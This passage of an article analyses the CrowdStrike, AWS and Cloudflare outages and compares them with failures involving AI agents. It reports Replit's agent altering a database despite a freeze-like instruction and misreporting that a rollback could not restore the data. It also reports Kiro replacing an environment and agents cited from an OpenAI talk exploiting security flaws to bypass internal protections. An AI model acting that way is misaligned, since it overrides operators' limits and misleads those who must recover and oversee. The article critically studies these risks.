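Other recent failures involved no AI agent, and the operators have described them in much more detail. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a new data file to Falcon, its attack-detection software, with patterns for it to look for. Part of Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel, where an error can crash the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

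CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition behind the patterns, which listed 21 input values, and the code that used the patterns, which supplied only 20. Earlier patterns accepted anything as the 21st value, so Falcon never had to read it. One of the new patterns required a particular 21st value, so Falcon read past the end of the list. The web server that called the new `escape` with one argument too few had the same kind of fault.

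CrowdStrike checked the file before release, but its checking program also assumed there would be 21 values. The automated tests used patterns that accepted anything in the last position. In an earlier review, CrowdStrike said it had relied on this checker and on the success of previous releases, none of which had tested the faulty part.

The company did not release these files in stages. A staged release would probably have caught the error, because computers crashed the next time Windows sent Falcon the relevant kind of event. Customers also had little control over when the files arrived, so they could not delay a file until others had tried it.

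Recovery was slow because many computers crashed again each time they restarted. By July 29, ten days after the crashes began, about 99% of the usual number of Windows installations were back online. CrowdStrike has since added staged rollouts, a check that prevents reads past the end of the list, and settings that let customers choose when and where to install new files.

CrowdStrike accepts that its update caused the crashes. It wrote the analysis itself, but it included a record of the memory error from an affected computer and hired two outside firms to review the code. An outside engineer therefore has much more to examine than in the Kiro case.

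### An outdated plan at AWS

On October 19, 2025, customers in one AWS region lost access to DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how automation removed the service's network addresses.

One program, the planner, regularly works out which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the enactor, apply its plans to the public directory in which customers' software looks up the addresses. Before starting on a plan, each enactor checks once that it is newer than the plan already in use. That night one of them was unusually slow:

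| Slow enactor | Fast enactor | Plan in use for DynamoDB |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that its plan is newer, then meets delays | Not yet involved | An earlier plan |
| Is still delayed | Applies a much newer plan | The newest plan |
| Applies its own plan, which is now old | Begins deleting old plans | The old plan |
| Has finished with DynamoDB | Deletes the old plan | None |

The slow enactor's check was correct when it was made, but out of date by the time the enactor changed the addresses. Zheng, Long and colleagues addressed this weakness by rechecking an agent's conditions in the same step as the change. The clean-up also lacked a basic safeguard against deleting a plan that was in use.

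The automation could not repair the damage, because deleting the active plan left it unable to apply any other. Engineers had to repair some of their own internal tools first, and restored the addresses by hand after about two and a half hours. By then the system that starts new virtual machines had a backlog it could not clear, and AWS had no established procedure for this. That system did not fully recover until the following afternoon. AWS switched off the planner and enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault.

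There is no competing version of AWS's account of the cause comparable to those about Kiro. But the account comes from the operator itself, and it explains the sequence of events better than it explains why nobody found the fault earlier.

### Cloudflare's doubled file

On November 18, 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, changed the permissions on a database so that users could see more of the tables they already had access to. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a program used this database to build a file for detecting automated visitors. The program's query didn't specify which part of the database to read, so after the change it returned many entries twice.

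The software that handles Cloudflare's traffic crashed when a file grew beyond the software's size limit. The missing safeguard was adequate verification of the file, which Cloudflare had generated itself and checked less strictly than files from its users.

Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually, but this gave little protection because each new version of the file went to the whole network. The gradual rollout also made the fault harder to find. Every five minutes the program rebuilt the file, sometimes from a part of the database with the new permissions and sometimes from a part without them. The network therefore failed and recovered repeatedly, which looked to the engineers like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, happened to fail at the same time, reinforcing this mistaken impression.

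Once the engineers knew what to roll back, the fix was simple. They stopped the program, replaced the file with an earlier copy, and restarted the affected software. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the first errors.

Again, nobody outside Cloudflare appears to have offered a competing explanation. The company's own first explanation was wrong, and it published that explanation as part of the record.

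### Causes that agents share with other automation

The failures at CrowdStrike, AWS and Cloudflare began with changes to a data file, a set of addresses and a permission, respectively, not to program code. An agent allowed to change settings but not code could therefore still cause a large outage.

In each of these cases, what the operator had checked also differed from what later ran. CrowdStrike's check was based on a value that the code never supplied, and the AWS enactor relied on a check made before the delay. Cloudflare's engineers had assumed that the query would keep returning entries from only one part of the database. The Amazon engineer made a similar mistake by following old advice.

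Several failures were worse because the faulty change or error spread widely. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare each sent a faulty file everywhere at once, and Amazon says its retail systems let one person's error spread too far. Excessive permissions are also an old problem, as Amazon argues in the case of Kiro. Many safeguards against bad changes by agents are therefore ordinary good practice that operators need even if they don't use agents.

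### What agents add

The main difference is the range of actions an agent may choose. AWS's enactor could only apply and delete plans. Its fault was hard to find, but an engineer could in principle have found it by studying the program and the possible orders of events. Kiro could do anything its user's role allowed, including replacing a whole environment, a step nobody had programmed in advance, so the only complete list of what such an agent might do is its permissions.

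Operators can also mistake an instruction for a control. When a company freezes changes in a conventional release system, the software blocks all releases. Lemkin's instruction to Replit's agent resembled such a freeze, but the agent could still change the database.

An agent may also misreport the damage. Replit's agent wrongly said that a rollback would not restore the data, and a less persistent user might have given up on recovering it. People also make mistakes about outages, as Cloudflare's engineers did when they suspected an attack. But if an operator relies on one agent to make a change, report what went wrong and advise on recovery, the operator has no independent account of what happened or how to fix it.

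Engineers followed outdated wikis long before AI. AI tools can add to the problem because their summaries can leave out details that might alert an engineer reading the original page, such as its date or the name of a system that no longer exists.

### Should agents respond to outages first?

Most companies that run online services keep an engineer on call to respond when monitoring software raises an alarm. Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that AI agents should respond first and call a person only when a problem is new to them. He has a commercial interest, since he is building a product for this purpose.

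Tane argues that operators set their alarms to ignore small problems because waking an engineer for each one would be intolerable. An agent doesn't need sleep, so it could investigate a slight rise in errors or an unusually long queue before users notice. He also wants agents to examine each proposed change before release, for example by checking whether a database conversion would lock a table that customers are using.

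He is more cautious about repairs than his title suggests. In his scheme, a successful investigation ends in either an automatic action or a proposed code change with the evidence attached, which an engineer accepts or rejects. He advises teams to start by giving an agent read access and one noisy alarm, then compare its conclusions with their engineers' for two weeks.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to resolve many outages but worries about the rare one that is too complicated for them. Tane assumes that an agent will recognise such an outage and call someone, whereas Hochstein expects agents to try several repairs first and make the outage worse. The engineers who take over would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done, possibly while the agents were still making changes.

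Hochstein also argues that better models may be harder to predict. He cites an OpenAI talk about agents that used previously unknown security flaws to get past internal protections and finish their work. Engineers can usually guess what a colleague would consider reasonable, but they have much less basis for guessing what an agent would.

His prediction is not evidence that such an outage will happen, but AWS's report describes a similar failure involving much simpler automation. During the October failure, a system that checks the health of machines put new ones into service before their network settings had arrived. It removed them when they failed its checks and returned them when they passed. The extra work overloaded the checking system, which triggered an automatic response that took working machines out of service as well. Engineers had to switch that response off before the service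 could recover.

The Cloudflare outage gives Tane some support. Cloudflare's engineers took about two hours to become confident that the file was to blame, and an agent that pursued several explanations at once might have found it sooner. But the agent might also have been misled, as the engineers were, by the coincidental failure of Cloudflare's status page. Palcuie (2026), drawing on his work as a reliability engineer at Anthropic, reports in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that Claude is very good at reading logs but still confuses correlation with cause.

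Some practitioners would let AI agents investigate incidents but not make changes. In *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, Salter (2026) reports that Beth Adele Long, who studies how people handle incidents, favours read-only access during an outage because any permission powerful enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous. She adds that an AI's bad predictions harm responders' performance much more than its good ones help.

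Some companies already let agents decide whether to wake someone. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how Claude reads the company's alarms and applies written rules, such as a limit on the error rate, to decide whether a problem can wait until morning. In DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), Nawaz Dhandala, who runs a monitoring company, says he would now let an agent respond first, though he would not have six months earlier. In his system, the agent prepares a repair and an engineer still reviews it.

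The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about write access. An agent that only investigates can still mislead people or fail to alert them, but it can't damage the service directly. If the agent is also allowed to make repairs, engineers need to be able to revoke that permission immediately, as AWS engineers did when they switched off their own automation. Revoking it has to work while the service is failing, and the agent must not be able to restore its own access.

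### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports are good evidence that a particular failure can happen but poor evidence of how often it does, because they leave out the changes that went well. Suppose agents at one company make a million changes and cause ten outages, while agents at another make a thousand changes and cause five. The first company has twice as many outages to report, but each change at the second is 500 times as likely to cause one.

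Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. It may be right, but it hasn't published the numbers of changes and failures needed to check. The few well-known cases don't show that agents are unusually dangerous either, because successful repairs rarely make the news.

Companies also choose what to disclose. AWS promises a public report when a failure has a broad and significant effect on customers, as the DynamoDB failure clearly did. The Cost Explorer interruption affected one service in one region, and the public learned about it because employees spoke to a newspaper. Smaller failures, and harmful commands that someone stopped in time, may never become public.

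News coverage can also exaggerate the share of outages that AI agents cause, even if it misses most of their failures. Journalists would probably have ignored a fault in a cost-tracking tool if an AI agent had not been involved.

People who describe an incident often benefit from a particular explanation. Amazon sells Kiro, so it benefits when readers blame permissions instead of the agent. Quinn argues that AWS usually handles its failures openly, and that it published two rebuttals in three weeks only because the reports blamed AI. He makes his living as a critic and adviser on AWS costs, and his article is partly satire, but the Kiro statement is indeed brief compared with the detailed DynamoDB report.

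Amazon's anonymous employees may also have motives. The company cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026 while pressing its engineers to use AI. The employees' accounts could still be true, and the employees may have known more than the company's press office. But without a published timeline and the agent's logs, an outsider can't tell which version is more accurate.

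### Surveys by companies that sell a remedy

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of 300 senior engineering leaders said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Undo, which sells debugging software, ran the survey among large US and British companies with complex, critical systems.

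This suggests that such incidents are common at companies of that kind. It doesn't show how risky each change is, because a company with one incident in 100,000 changes counts the same as one with fifty in 1,000. The headline figure also lacks a comparison with code that people wrote, and large companies had outages long before AI. The phrase "linked to" leaves managers to judge the cause, and they may not have investigated it themselves.

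In the same survey, 93% of the leaders said that an AI error had led someone to misdiagnose the root cause of a problem. Managers may therefore have attributed some incidents to AI that had other causes, and overlooked AI's involvement in some that they attributed to people.

Nolan cites a more useful comparison by CodeRabbit, which sells code review tools and so also profits from concern about AI's mistakes. The study examined 470 proposed changes to open-source projects and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in code by people. These issues may not cause outages, since a reviewer may find them before release.
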